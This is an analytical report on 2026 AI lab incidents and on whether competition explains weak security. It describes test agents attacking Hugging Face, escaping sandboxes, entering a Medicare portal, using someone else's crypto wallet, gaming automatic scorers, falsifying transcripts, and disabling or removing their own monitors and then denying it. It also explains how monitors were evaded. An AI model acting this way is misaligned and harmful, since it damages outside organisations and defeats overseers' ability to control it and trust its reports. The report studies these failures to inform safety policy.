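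Agents also gained administrator access to part of OpenAI's cloud systems and obtained login tokens for the service that stores its secrets. OpenAI found no effect on customer data. But an outside thief would want similar access, so poor containment can also weaken a lab's protection against theft.

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) gives the best outside account of the agents themselves. Two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, worked at OpenAI for six days. They found that about 1,200 agents had sent more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Many had started with a test task that was accidentally impossible. These agents tried to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could trick it into passing them.

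In some of their reasoning logs, the agents wrote that the attack was outside their assigned task. Agents had also falsified small parts of about 7 per cent of the transcripts the investigators evaluated. A monitor that reads only an agent's own record of its actions could therefore miss some misconduct, so a lab needs a second record that the agent cannot change.

OpenAI found that the safeguards it already used on its commercial systems would have recognised the attack as unsafe, but it had not applied them to these tests. It later estimated that monitoring adds roughly 20 per cent to the computing power used, which gives some idea of how much computing power it saved. Three people told Reuters that OpenAI also lacked regular security reviews of the sandboxes, and that employees often modified them without always testing the changes for security problems. OpenAI told Reuters that it now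 reviews the sandboxes regularly.

It is only partly clear who was responsible for these choices. On-call staff made the decision in June, and OpenAI reports that in early July the leaders responsible for incident response did not understand the significance of the message board. Employees told The New York Times that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and its chief information security officer, Dane Stuckey, made many of the daily decisions about security. That does not show that either of them approved the shared credential or the missing monitors.

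OpenAI says its earlier controls balanced security and usefulness "based on OpenAI's understanding of the threat at the time", which mainly attributes their weakness to ignorance. DT Next's *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn’t Doing Enough About Security*, a syndicated New York Times story, describes emails seen by the Times that suggest another cause. Months before the attack, two employees warned executives that the newest models lacked proper monitoring during testing. Executives answered that the tests had to proceed as quickly as possible for OpenAI to release the models on time. The employees said that no extra security followed, while OpenAI said it took such concerns seriously.

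These emails are the strongest documentary link between haste and a missing safeguard in any of these incidents, but the link is indirect. The emails concerned monitoring during tests in general, and the prototype that did most of the damage had no release date to meet. Implicating competition would also require evidence that the date mattered because of a rival, since even a monopolist can be impatient to release a product.

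METR could not settle this because its investigation did not cover OpenAI's internal inquiry, OpenAI's planned repairs or the incidents during training in May. OpenAI could also remove non-public information before publication, although METR said that OpenAI had redacted nothing important to METR's conclusions except where noted.

### Escapes at Anthropic, Google and Meta

After the Hugging Face incident, Anthropic reviewed its own tests and found three cases in which Claude models had entered real organisations' systems without permission. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI, Anthropic Investigate Tens Of Thousands Of AI Incidents* reports that the models had reached the open internet from misconfigured test environments. Anadolu Agency reported in July 2026 that the cases dated back to April and that a malicious software package published by one of the models ran on 15 systems.

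The missing safeguard was a working barrier between the test environment and the internet. An engineer could have checked for one before starting by trying to reach an outside website from inside the environment, which might have taken minutes, or perhaps hours if the environment was complicated. Nothing published about these cases connects the omission to a deadline or a rival, and careful companies also make configuration mistakes.

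In each case, Anthropic left a way out open and did not notice that a model had used it until another company's accident prompted a search. A single wrong setting can explain the opening, but it doesn't explain why nobody was watching where the agents went. Anthropic would have needed automatic alerts or staff time to catch the breaches earlier, and both are continuing expenses.

DT Next notes that Google and Meta have also disclosed escapes. Those cases arose in tests run by Irregular, an outside company that tests AI models for security risks. A lab remains responsible for an agent running on its own model when it hires a specialist, though it may reasonably expect the specialist to know how to isolate a test. The lab could ask for proof of isolation before each test at little expense.

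One contractor's mistake can affect every lab that hires it, so the Google and Meta escapes may reflect a single weak procedure at Irregular rather than a separate decision by each lab. If so, they are little evidence of how each lab balances speed against safety, though they still suggest that neither lab inspected the arrangement closely enough.

### The Medicare portal and later discoveries

OpenAI's agents also entered a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and opened non-public files. Tom's Hardware reports that OpenAI took 84 days to notify Services Australia, which runs the portal. The harm was external because a foreign public agency had to deal with OpenAI's mistake.

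A list of permitted websites could have kept the agents out, but it would have prevented any task that required a wide search of the internet. Logging each site and raising an alert when an agent entered a restricted area would have interfered less with such tasks. OpenAI could easily have notified the agency once it knew about the breach. Finding breaches was harder because the company was searching what chief executive Sam Altman described as petabytes of activity logs. He admitted that OpenAI had not been as fast as it would have liked.

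In October, OpenAI published four more cases, all from June. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*, reported that the company rated two of them critical but had not discovered or disclosed them until months later. Financiarul's *OpenAI raportează patru incidente cu agenți AI* gives the details:

- **Unauthorised changes and downloads.** An agent looking for public information entered an organisation's internal system, changed it and downloaded 147,451 rows of non-public data. OpenAI rated this case critical.
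- **Hospital data.** After a government website blocked its request, a model kept trying until it obtained 24 years of data on hospital beds. OpenAI rated this case critical too.
- **A cryptocurrency payment.** An agent found somebody else's digital wallet and used it to buy something it needed for its task.
- **Forbidden internet access.** An agent that knew it was not allowed online used outside services to get around the restriction, and continued even after finishing its task.

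In the hospital case, the AI model checking the work marked some of the answers as correct and did not consistently report the unauthorised access. Yoshua Bengio, who led the writing of the *International AI Safety Report*, has suggested that such errors might have contributed to the Hugging Face attack, because a scorer that misses cheating rewards it and makes it more likely to happen again. If he is right, a better scorer would help contain agents as well as test them more accurately.

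After these disclosures, OpenAI's page listed 19 incidents between January and 6 October, most of them from May or June. The cluster could have come from a few weaknesses in a set-up that many agents shared. If so, treating the list as 19 separate decisions to save money or time would be misleading.

OpenAI had tightened its controls in August, but failures continued. On 20 September, a model in training got past network restrictions and contacted an outside chatbot. The monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes, and an employee acknowledged it three minutes later. The automatic shutdown then failed, and the run continued for another two and a half hours until engineers stopped it by hand.

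OpenAI had bought the safeguard in this case, so competition doesn't explain its absence. OpenAI may not have tested the shutdown properly, or may have tested it under conditions that differed from the real run. The staff's slow response is harder to explain. If this alert fell under OpenAI's 30-minute rule from August, staff missed the deadline for pausing the run by about two hours.

Two weeks later, agents interfered with the monitors themselves. The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026) reports that on 3 October an agent told not to send messages on the company's chat app switched off alerts meant for the security team. On 6 October, another agent removed its own monitor while copying code and then denied doing so. OpenAI had also seen several agents start software with monitoring switched off, and said it did not yet have a satisfying explanation.

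It may be difficult to explain why the agents acted as they did, but the missing safeguard was a familiar one. Under the principle of least privilege, which limits each program to the access its task requires, an agent should not be able to change the system that monitors it. Applying this principle to every coding agent could slow programmers down, because agents are most useful when they can edit many files without asking.

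The published cases are probably a small part of the total. Mills (2026), citing unnamed sources in the Axios article *Scoop*, reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were investigating tens of thousands of incidents, including sandbox escapes, attempts to avoid monitors and hijacked websites. Most had caused no known harm outside the labs, and some came from tests in which staff were trying to make models misbehave.

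The total is hard to interpret without the number of tests. A lab that flagged 2 per cent of 500,000 test runs, for example, would have 10,000 incidents to review. Anthropic reported that its Opus 5.5 model tried to escape a sandbox in 1.5 per cent of runs in one set of tests, but the company had designed those tasks to be impossible without escaping. A lab may therefore have a high count because it tests its models hard. The number of times an agent reached somebody else's system would be a better measure of poor containment.

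### What the omissions have in common

The table applies the four questions to the main cases. The burdens are rough judgements, because the companies have not published costs for most of these measures.

| Case | Missing or failed safeguard | Likely burden | Who decided | Link to haste or rivalry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI forum, 2023 | Limits on who could read design discussions | Little money; slower exchange of ideas | Unknown | No document about this choice |
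| Google documents | Unclear; possibly closer monitoring of insiders | Moderate | Unknown | None known |
| Hacktron at OpenAI | Separate logins; a divided codebase | Low for logins, higher for the codebase | Unknown | None specific to these choices |
| Recording device at OpenAI | Control of entry to a meeting room | Low | Unknown | None known |
| Cathedral at Anthropic | Stronger separation of outside business software | Moderate | Unknown | A columnist's opinion |
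| Hugging Face | Separate credentials; monitoring; stopping after an alert | Low for credentials; more computing power and some lost testing time for the rest | On-call staff after the June alert; otherwise unclear | Emails about monitoring and release dates |
| Anthropic's three cases | A check that the test was isolated; alerts | Low for the check, continuing for alerts | Unknown | None known |
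| Google and Meta tests | Proof that the contractor had isolated the test | Low | Unknown | None known |
| Medicare portal | Alerts about restricted sites; prompt notice | Moderate, mostly for searching logs | Unknown | None known |
| Failed shutdown, September | A shutdown that worked in practice | Low to test, possibly hard to make reliable | Probably no deliberate choice | None known |

Price alone cannot explain most of these omissions. A separate login or a network check costs almost nothing compared with training a frontier model. According to Mills, security researchers agree that simple fixes would have prevented some aspects of the Hugging Face episode. A lab that skips such measures is more likely to be rushed, careless or unaware of the danger than unable to pay.

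Those causes are hard to tell apart in the published record. OpenAI's quick return to testing in July could reflect haste or a belief that engineers had fixed the problem. The June alert is stronger evidence against simple ignorance, because responders saw that agents were using a message board and probing the network. They underestimated where this could lead, a mistake that is easier to understand because nobody had documented such a large group of agents attacking a company before.

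The monitoring gap at OpenAI comes closest to meeting the conditions for the claim about competition. A stronger measure was available, the company knew about it because it used it elsewhere, and the emails suggest that executives prioritized the schedule. There is no evidence on whether they would have chosen differently without a close rival.

Similar failures at several labs suggest a common practice. Engineers designed many test environments when models could not break out of them, and may have kept those designs as models improved. They could have done so because every lab was racing, or because the whole field learned about the danger at the same time. Comparing the labs with a university or government institute that ran similar tests would help distinguish these explanations. If those testers left the same gaps with no product to sell, competition would be a less convincing explanation.

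### Why candid labs look worse

A lab can report only the incidents it finds, and it can keep many of those private. Suppose two labs each have 40 escapes in a year. The first detects 80 per cent and publishes all of them, while the second detects 20 per cent and publishes half. The public would see 32 escapes at the first lab and four at the second, although their containment was equally poor.

OpenAI's record therefore can't be compared directly with that of a lab that has published less. OpenAI released a long technical report, gave METR more than a thousand transcripts and maintains a public list of incidents. But some of what people know about OpenAI came from others. Hugging Face was the first to announce the July attack, Australia's prime minister revealed the Medicare breach, and journalists uncovered the 2023 intrusion.

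Companies are also selective about the causes they report. A company can describe a software flaw without embarrassing anyone in particular, but admitting that managers rejected a safeguard to meet a deadline could lead to lawsuits or dismissals. So the lack of documents about rivalry in most of these cases is only weak evidence that rivalry played no part.

Outside investigators face some of the same pressure. METR acknowledged that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting researchers in after future incidents, and that this concern influenced some of its drafting and redaction decisions. It stands by its conclusions. It has also called for independent investigations of root causes. The Decoder reports that these could take weeks or months and would examine whether a lab's planned fixes were likely to work. To test the claim about competition, investigators would also need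 the messages in which managers chose the safeguards.

The Cyber Safety Review Board, a US government body, used to investigate major cybersecurity threats. According to Mother Jones, the Trump administration cut it in January 2025, 18 months before the attack on Hugging Face. METR's investigators were able to enter OpenAI's offices because the company invited them.

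## What staff, former staff and executives say

Labs rarely publish the messages in which managers choose or reject a safeguard, so much of what outsiders know about those decisions comes from current and former employees. These employees can describe accurately what happened and still be wrong about the reason, particularly if they were not in the meeting where managers made the decision.

| Witness | Position | What they were placed to see | Possible interest |
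|---|---|---|---|
| Leopold Aschenbrenner | Researcher on an OpenAI safety team until 2024 | Daily security in the office, managers' reaction to his warning | A dispute with the company that dismissed him |
| David Robinson | Led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports until October 2026 | Launch schedules, test results, colleagues' backgrounds | Public attention; a loss on any OpenAI shares he still holds if his criticism hurts the company |
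| Alan Chan and Sam Manning | Researchers at GovAI | Published reports; they have also written a paper with senior lab staff | Influence for their institute's policy work |
| Mark Chen | OpenAI's chief research officer | Training and release schedules across the company | Good reason to play down problems |
| Dario Amodei | Anthropic's chief executive | Budgets, release dates and the reasons for both | Rules that also bind his rivals |

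### A security memo and a dismissal

While at OpenAI, Aschenbrenner wrote an internal memo arguing that the company could not protect its weights and algorithmic insights from foreign thieves. In a 2024 podcast, summarised by Transformer's *OpenAI employee says he was fired for raising security concerns to board*, he said that he raised his concerns with the board, that human resources gave him a formal warning, and that OpenAI later dismissed him.

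Aschenbrenner and OpenAI disagree about why he was dismissed. In remarks quoted by NDTV, Aschenbrenner said the company had told him explicitly that the memo was a major reason. The other reason was that he had sent three outside researchers a document on future safety and security measures for comment, which OpenAI considered a leak. Woo and Palazzolo, reporters at The Information, had earlier reported, citing one unnamed person, that he was dismissed for alleged leaking. They also said he was an ally of Ilya Sutskever, who had taken part in the failed attempt to remove chief executive Sam Altman. The AI newsletter thezvi warned in *OpenAI #8* that readers were hearing only Aschenbrenner's side. OpenAI told The New York Times in July 2024 that his security concerns had not led to his departure, and it disputed his description of its security.

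The description of OpenAI's security could be accurate regardless of who is right about the dismissal. In his 2024 essay series Situational Awareness, Aschenbrenner wrote that thousands of people across the labs had access to the most important secrets, that background checks and internal barriers were almost absent, and that staff stored sensitive material on ordinary online office software. As an OpenAI employee, he could have seen much of this at his own company, but not at the others.

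Some documents support him. OpenAI's own account of the 2023 forum intrusion implied that every employee could read sensitive design details. He also cites the indictment of the Google engineer, which describes how the man pasted source code into a note-taking app, turned the notes into PDFs, uploaded them and was not caught right away.

Aschenbrenner's claims about foreign spies go beyond what he could observe. He quotes the investor Marc Andreessen, who said he assumed China was downloading American labs' research every night. Aschenbrenner also predicted in 2024 that the labs would leak key breakthroughs to China within 12 to 24 months. Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem* cites a September 2026 estimate by Mozilla that open-weight models, many of them Chinese, were just over four months behind the leading closed American ones. Such a narrow gap would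 fit his prediction, but China's strong researchers could also explain it.

Aschenbrenner blames competition for the labs' weak security. He argues that a measure that slows research by 10 per cent may hurt a lab that adopts it alone, even though the country would gain if every lab did. The budget illustration gave a similar result for a lab with two equal rivals, but not for a lab with one. His claim that the country would gain assumes that the whole American lead would otherwise leak to foreign rivals. If only 5 per cent of it would leak, even a measure that stopped every leak would not be worth a 10 per cent slowdown.

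His comparison with trading firms complicates this explanation. Firms such as Jane Street compete fiercely, and by his account an employee could give away a firm's advantage in an hour's conversation, yet these firms keep their secrets. He thinks labs could easily match them but reject even basic measures that have any cost. Competition alone therefore doesn't make a company careless. A trading firm loses money almost immediately when a rival learns its method, whereas a lab whose methods reach a foreign intelligence service may not notice any difference in its revenue for years. Labs' weak security may therefore result as much from delayed losses and harm that falls on others as from rivalry.

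### Less time for tests

The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that OpenAI had cut the time for safety tests from months to days. It cited eight people familiar with the testing and said the company was under pressure to release models quickly and stay ahead. One person who had tested GPT-4 said testers discovered some dangerous abilities only two months into the work. OpenAI replied that automated tests had made the process more efficient and that it had struck a good balance between speed and thoroughness.

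The two accounts are compatible. Automation can run known tests faster, but it helps less with dangers nobody has thought to test for. Suppose testers exploring a model at a steady pace find half of its hidden dangers in two months, with discoveries slowing as fewer dangers remain. They would find about 8 per cent in the first week. Whether OpenAI's shorter tests were weaker depends on how much of this exploration it dropped, which is unclear from both the complaint and the reply.

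Chen, an OpenAI executive, has since confirmed part of the story. In 2026, he announced that the safety teams would report to Mia Glaese, the company's vice-president for research and safety, so that they could influence decisions about models and releases earlier. *三大巨头接连翻车，大模型的安全防线怎么总绷不住？* (苗, 2026), an article on the Chinese site Huxiu, quotes him in translation as writing that OpenAI was training models much faster and that release cycles had become much shorter, which made safety work harder to coordinate than ever.

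Chen had little to gain from admitting this, so his admission is good evidence that schedules have tightened. However, he did not say that rivals were the reason, and release cycles can also shorten because a lab's tools have improved. He described a coordination problem rather than a decision to skip tests.

Earlier complaints from OpenAI are similar. Jan Leike, who led its work on alignment (making AI systems act as people intend), resigned in May 2024. *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety* (Goldman and Kahn, 2024) reported his statement that safety had taken second place to products. OpenAI had promised his team a fifth of its computing power, and the press later reported that the team never received it. Whether OpenAI kept that promise is easier to check than whether it put products first, but the promise concerned research rather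 than security.

Slashdot's *Is the Altruistic OpenAI Gone?* summarises an Atlantic article based on interviews with more than 90 current and former employees. According to the article, Altman was "seemingly trying to circumvent safety processes for expediency" before the board removed him in 2023, and the board had learned of a breach of the company's deployment safety rules. Woo and Palazzolo note that a board-led investigation later exonerated him. The motive for expediency could have been fear of a rival or ordinary impatience.

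### Robinson's account of OpenAI's culture

David Robinson resigned from OpenAI shortly before publishing an essay in The Atlantic in October 2026. He had worked there for three and a half years, led the drafting of its current Preparedness Framework and overseen the safety reports on 12 major launches. The Indian Express' *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’* quotes his complaint that the company "sprints from one launch to the next" without enough care.

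As far as Robinson knew, he never met a colleague at OpenAI who had experience keeping aircraft, nuclear reactors or the financial system safe, according to extracts in the newsletter thezvi. OpenAI could check this claim against its staff records. A company of its size could easily afford to hire such people, so cost can't explain their absence. Their methods might slow the company down, though, because they involve careful planning and several layers of protection.

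Robinson blames the company's culture. OpenAI releases a system, sees what goes wrong and fixes it, an approach it calls iterative deployment. In an interview in WBOI's *Ex-OpenAI safety lead David Robinson warns of 'broken' tech culture* (2026), he said this worked well for chatbots but not for agents that act in the world. He wants labs to work more like airports, where a tired mechanic can make a mistake without causing a disaster. Mint's *‘No place to grow artificial minds’* quotes his view that people who succeeded through "extreme confidence" tend to lack the humility this requires.

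On Robinson's account, a lab with the same people and the same history of success would make many of the same mistakes even without rivals. Competition may have helped form the culture, but his examples don't show that it did. They include two containment failures that OpenAI reported and safeguards that Anthropic accidentally disabled through wrong settings.

He also distinguishes alignment, which nobody has solved, from problems that other industries have learned to manage. He told The New York Times' Ezra Klein that alignment is a scientific problem that labs don't know how to solve, not a matter of effort or resources. His testimony therefore supports a mixed explanation, in which labs ignore known methods for containment and have no adequate method for alignment.

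Former colleagues supported much of his criticism. Joshua Achiam, who left OpenAI in July, agreed that professional safety engineering was not well enough established in AI. Miles Brundage, another former employee, said he regretted helping to spread the term "iterative deployment" because it had given companies an excuse to be sloppy. He still favours learning from real use, but objects to releasing products with known flaws, which speeds up releases but teaches people little.

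An OpenAI employee who posts as roon defended iterative deployment as a massive success. Roon argued that if AI is now too dangerous to scale much further, the industry will have learned this through iterative deployment. This is a reasonable defence of releasing chatbots early. It applies less well to the attack on Hugging Face, because OpenAI had not released the agents involved and was supposed to be keeping them away from outside systems.

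In response to Robinson, OpenAI said it pauses training or holds back models when it needs to slow down. Mint reports that OpenAI is also working with more outside evaluators and improving its real-time monitoring.

Talking Points Memo's *Oh Hey, More AI Stuff* considers how reliable Robinson is. He is not a programmer or data scientist, and his job was to explain technical work to outsiders. He joined without strong views about catastrophic risk, so he is less likely to have come looking for proof of it, though he may have absorbed his colleagues' assumptions since. He should know a lot about launches and how safety findings were treated, but less about whether engineers could have built a better sandbox.

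Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes thezvi, thinks that Anthropic puts considerable effort into its safety culture, although he finds serious gaps there too. His evidence is mainly his own conversations, and he says the effort shows when he talks to the lab's technical staff. If he is right, two labs facing much the same competition have developed different cultures, so managers must have some choice.

### Safeguards switched off inside the labs

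Chan and Manning made a narrower claim at a briefing in Washington on 29 September 2026. Gioino (2026) reports in *'We can't trust them completely'* that Chan said models inside the labs had not necessarily gone through much safety testing and that "internal safeguards have not been deployed". He thought this might have contributed to some recent incidents but did not name any.

Neither man works at a lab, so this is an outside expert reading of the evidence. The labs' own statements support part of it. OpenAI said it had intentionally left safeguards off in the test that led to the Hugging Face attack, and Anthropic said its escaped models were running without the monitoring it uses on public versions. These statements cover particular tests and don't show how often models run without such protections in everyday internal use.

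A lab can reasonably switch off a filter to measure a model's full ability, but it then needs to watch the model more closely. Anthropic ran its tests without its usual monitoring, while OpenAI reported that its monitoring had failed to flag what the agents were doing. It is unclear from Chan's words whether managers accepted weak monitoring to save time or because they thought the test environment was secure.

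Chan also questioned the safety results that labs publish before a release, because they may not reflect the conditions in which a model has run. For instance, a customer might read that a model refused nearly every dangerous request while staff were using a version without the same restrictions. Outsiders who rely on the published results could then overestimate how safe the lab is internally.

### What witnesses risk by speaking

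Former employees can speak more freely than current ones, but they may also be angry or want to justify leaving. After Robinson's essay, some people online demanded that anyone who resigns for reasons of conscience disclose how many shares they own and how many they have sold. Wealth makes resigning easier, but an employee who still owns shares in a company has no obvious reason to invent a safety problem there. Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher who resigned in September 2026 over fears that AI could destroy humanity, left before his equity had vested.

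Current staff risk their jobs if they share evidence. In early October, OpenAI said it had dismissed three employees, whom press accounts identified as safety or alignment researchers, for mishandling sensitive information in breach of its policies. Achiam replied that it mattered what kind of information was involved, because OpenAI had taken a drastic step without explaining what could justify it. A lab needs some secrecy to be secure, and RAND's scale for algorithmic insights calls for more. But secrecy rules also make it harder for staff to support their warnings with documents, so a lack of documents is weak evidence that a warning is false.

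Some resignations reveal little about safeguards. Mrinank Sharma, who led Anthropic's Safeguards Research team, left in February 2026 and wrote that he had seen how hard it is to let values govern actions. Entrepreneur's *AI Researchers Are Quitting OpenAI and Anthropic* notes that he gave no specific reason for leaving. Tech Brew (2026) quotes him on "pressures to set aside what matters most", which could come from rivals, customers or colleagues.

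### Whether rivals set the pace

Some former staff name competition as the cause. Steven Adler, who worked on safety at OpenAI before leaving (Fortune, 2025), called the race to build human-level AI a risky gamble and argued that rivals that might cut corners push even a responsible lab to speed up. His argument is general, like those based on race models, and he did not tie it to a particular safeguard.

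*How the Clash Between Money and Safety Created a Monumental Crisis*, a Wall Street Journal story from September 2026 syndicated in Hindustan Times, reports that OpenAI set its latest model to work on a famous mathematical problem after seeing online rumours that Anthropic had already solved it. Both companies were also preparing to sell shares to the public, possibly before the end of the year. Anthropic filed its paperwork in June and announced three days later that it was on a path to AI that could improve itself. Less than a week later, OpenAI published a similar plan and said the same day that it had also filed.

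This is good evidence that the two labs watch and respond to each other. It is weaker evidence about security, since the story does not describe a manager rejecting a safeguard because of the other company. Planned share sales could either weaken or strengthen security. Investors may pay more for the lab with the best model, but a serious break-in shortly before the sale could lower the price.

On 12 September, Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay that proposed outside evaluators embedded in the labs, an industry agreement on the speed of progress, and global cooperation. Anthropic committed to embedding outside evaluators without waiting for others. Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk agreed that development needed to slow down.

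Amodei's request for an agreement suggests that he expects to lose something important by slowing down alone, since without rivals he could slow down whenever he wanted. He is well placed to know. But his essay is about the speed of AI progress in general, so it doesn't show that competition made Anthropic misconfigure a test or leave a sandbox unwatched. A chief executive may also prefer to blame the industry for his own company's mistakes.

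Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chip maker Nvidia, called Amodei's concerns a "distraction", according to Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company’s safety culture is broken*. He said that labs running unsafe experiments should shut down, and that companies can face civil and criminal liability for what their agents do. But liability is a weaker deterrent when a breach goes undetected or the harm exceeds a lab's assets. Nvidia also sells most of the chips that the labs use for training, so a slowdown could cost it sales.

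In Persuasion's *Sebastian Mallaby on AI Safety and the Race for Superintelligence*, Mallaby, who is Hassabis's biographer, points out that founders created OpenAI to be safer than DeepMind, and then Anthropic to be safer than OpenAI. He calls the first rivalry "a competitive safety thing". Competition can thus give a lab a reason to look after safety, though each new lab also added a competitor to the race. Mallaby thinks the founders act as they do because people generally accept technological risk. His interviewer adds Geoffrey Hinton's idea that the thrill of discovery is hard to resist, which would affect even a scientist with no rivals.

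In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed experts rated the expected severity of competition at 3.49 out of 5, level with dangerous AI capabilities and above 22 other risks. They estimated a 16.6 per cent chance (confidence interval 12.0 to 21.6) that competition would lead to catastrophe within five years if organisations and governments continued as before. A catastrophe meant, for example, more than a million deaths or $100 billion in losses.

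With practical countermeasures, the estimate fell to between 5 and 10 per cent, while five other risks stayed above 10 per cent. So the experts seem to regard competition as dangerous but more manageable than some other risks.

The survey can't establish that competition weakens security. Its definition of the risk already described a race as making developers more likely to release unsafe systems, so the experts were judging how bad the results would be. The questions also covered releases rather than stolen weights or escaped test agents. The experts answered in late 2025, before the incidents of the following summer. The researchers describe the figures as beliefs rather than measured frequencies.

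### Who gains from common rules

Critics suspect that the leading labs want rules partly to protect their position. Max von Thun, director of Open Markets Institute Europe, told Tom's Hardware that OpenAI and Anthropic have few lasting advantages over cheaper competitors, and warned against letting them form a "safety cartel". Kristy Loke, an AI governance researcher at King's College London, found the timing of the calls to slow down "very suspicious", because Chinese open-weight models were undercutting American companies. President Trump also suggested that the executives had other motives.

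Von Thun and Loke believe that the labs' safety concerns are genuine. A rule can protect both the public and the leading companies. If every lab had to slow down equally, for example, today's leaders would keep their lead and face less pressure to spend on chips. Some sceptics quoted by The Wall Street Journal think that OpenAI and Anthropic have financial rather than safety-related reasons to delay their share sales.

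The charge of self-interest gives outsiders a reason to discount what executives say about danger. It gives them less reason to doubt what executives say about competition, because the charge depends on cheaper rivals being a threat. An executive who feared those rivals enough to seek protection from them might well rush a test too.

Outsiders can learn more from the details of the rules a lab supports. Restrictions only on Chinese models or open weights would place little burden on the lab itself. Support for independent security tests of its own systems, with penalties for failure, would be harder to explain as protectionism. Von Thun prefers rules that companies don't write themselves, such as the European Union's AI Act, which requires developers of the most powerful models to maintain cybersecurity measures and report serious incidents.

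## Costly safeguards that labs accepted, and why

In 2026, OpenAI twice stopped training its best model to rebuild a sandbox, which a lab that always chose the cheapest safeguard would not do. Anthropic also stopped some of its training and testing, and moved about 150 engineers to security, reliability and privacy. These decisions took time away from research and new products, which race models predict labs will be least willing to give up.

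| Measure | Timing and duration | What the lab gave up | What came before it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic discards part of a training run | February 2026; three days of training | The time and computing power | The model was learning to cheat; no outside harm |
| Anthropic freezes changes to its training environments | April; about a month | New tasks for training models | A backlog of faulty tasks; no outside harm that Anthropic knew of |
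| Anthropic moves staff to security | From April; most teams finished by early summer | Engineers' time and most new features | A more capable model; two accidental leaks in early 2026 |
| OpenAI pauses training of models meant for release | Summer; two weeks | Research time | The attack on Hugging Face |
| OpenAI holds back its largest training run | Until 28 August | Progress on later versions of Astra | The attack, and signs of Critical cyber ability |
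| Anthropic halts cyber tests and riskier training | August; up to several weeks | Test results and training time | Three break-ins by its models |
| OpenAI limits Astra's cyber features | From its September release; no end date | Some sales and usefulness | Astra's Critical rating, and the attack by other models |
| OpenAI pauses training again | 20 September to 1 October | 11 days | A model in training reached the internet |
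| OpenAI drops a planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra | September | An October product | Failed internal tests |

### OpenAI's two pauses

After the July attack, OpenAI stopped its frontier models from running in research systems wherever they could execute code or reach the internet. Engineers soon restored a more limited way to run code, then checked each workload before letting it resume. They moved safety and alignment work to the new environments first, which reduced the risk that better security would delay safety research.

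The two-week pause covered reinforcement learning on the latest models that OpenAI intended to release. Fortune (2026) reported that smaller training runs and evaluations continued. The largest run stayed on hold longer. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that it restarted on 28 August, after the company put new safety and security requirements in place. If the hold began when OpenAI stopped the cyber tests on 20 July, it lasted less than six weeks. Some smaller experimental runs had still not restarted in September.

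The September pause has also ended. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes OpenAI as saying it resumed reinforcement learning and internal use of its frontier models on 1 October. During the pause, teams of AI agents tried to break out of OpenAI's research environments. They found previously unknown software flaws and incorrect settings that let them escape sandboxes, move between systems and reach the live internet. OpenAI fixed these and barred internet access before it resumed training.

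OpenAI gave up 11 days of frontier training to repair its security, but it decided for itself when the repairs were good enough. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that METR and Redwood Research had found further weaknesses in a pilot review earlier in the year, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitors. OpenAI told both groups it had patched all the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified this. The pause did not solve the problem, as agents also interfered with monitors on 3 and 6 October, within a week of the restart.

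### Limits on finished models

OpenAI trained Astra to refuse more requests for help with cyberattacks. In tests designed to trick the models into giving forbidden help, Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests, compared with 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI at first offered the most advanced cyber functions only to a small group of testers, and planned to extend them to more defenders through a programme called Daybreak Blue.

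These restrictions also affect honest customers. OpenAI warned that its checks could slow or stop legitimate work, including long tasks unrelated to security. A ChatGPT user can review a paused action and continue, but a task sent through the API stops. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that the limits will also prevent some agencies and businesses from fixing flaws in their own systems, even though the safeguard is meant to protect them.

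Limiting one function costs a lab less than withholding the whole model, because the lab can still sell everything else. OpenAI had also delayed parts of Astra's development. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) suggested this might be the first time a frontier lab had committed to slowing one of its own models because of the model's cyber capabilities.

OpenAI went further with GPT-6.1 Astra and dropped its planned October release. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model gave up less easily on hard tasks but did not meet the standard for staying within its authorisation or telling users clearly what it had done. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Cancels GPT-6.1 Astra Debut After Tests Flag Safety Concerns* reports that internal tests found more deception than in the earlier model. No public failure of GPT-6.1 forced the decision. But customers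 dislike an agent that exceeds its instructions and misreports its work, so a company concerned only with sales might have withheld it too.

### Anthropic's work before and after its incidents

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes two costly training decisions made before its July disclosures. In February, staff noticed that Claude Mythos Preview was learning to reward hack, or earn training rewards without properly doing the task. They went back to a copy of the model from three days earlier and changed the tasks that had taught it the behaviour.

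By spring, Anthropic was producing training environments faster than it could check them. It froze all changes to them for roughly a month in April and rebuilt the system. Staff flagged more than 10 per cent of the environments for problems such as broken tasks, and brought them back only after repairs and a new review.

To test why this matters, Anthropic later deliberately trained a model on 80 environments that allowed cheating. In simulations, the model tried to break out of its sandbox and attack other companies' systems. The same model before this training, and several of Anthropic's public models, did not misbehave as much. The freeze may therefore have reduced harm outside the company, although a model that has learned to cheat is also a worse product.

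Anthropic began its wider security effort in early April as well. Alongside the 150 product engineers, some researchers left model training to work on safeguards and security, and product teams paused most new features. Each team had to meet strict criteria before returning to its usual work. If each engineer cost $500,000 a year, three months of work by all 150 would cost about $19 million. The delayed features may have cost more.

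Anthropic reduced the number of people and programs with standing access to weights and customer data, and set its computing clusters to block outgoing traffic by default. It acknowledges that this effort missed evaluations, especially those run by other organisations. The Gordon–Loeb model would predict this gap, because failures in evaluations mostly hurt people outside the company. Anthropic may also simply have overlooked the contractors.

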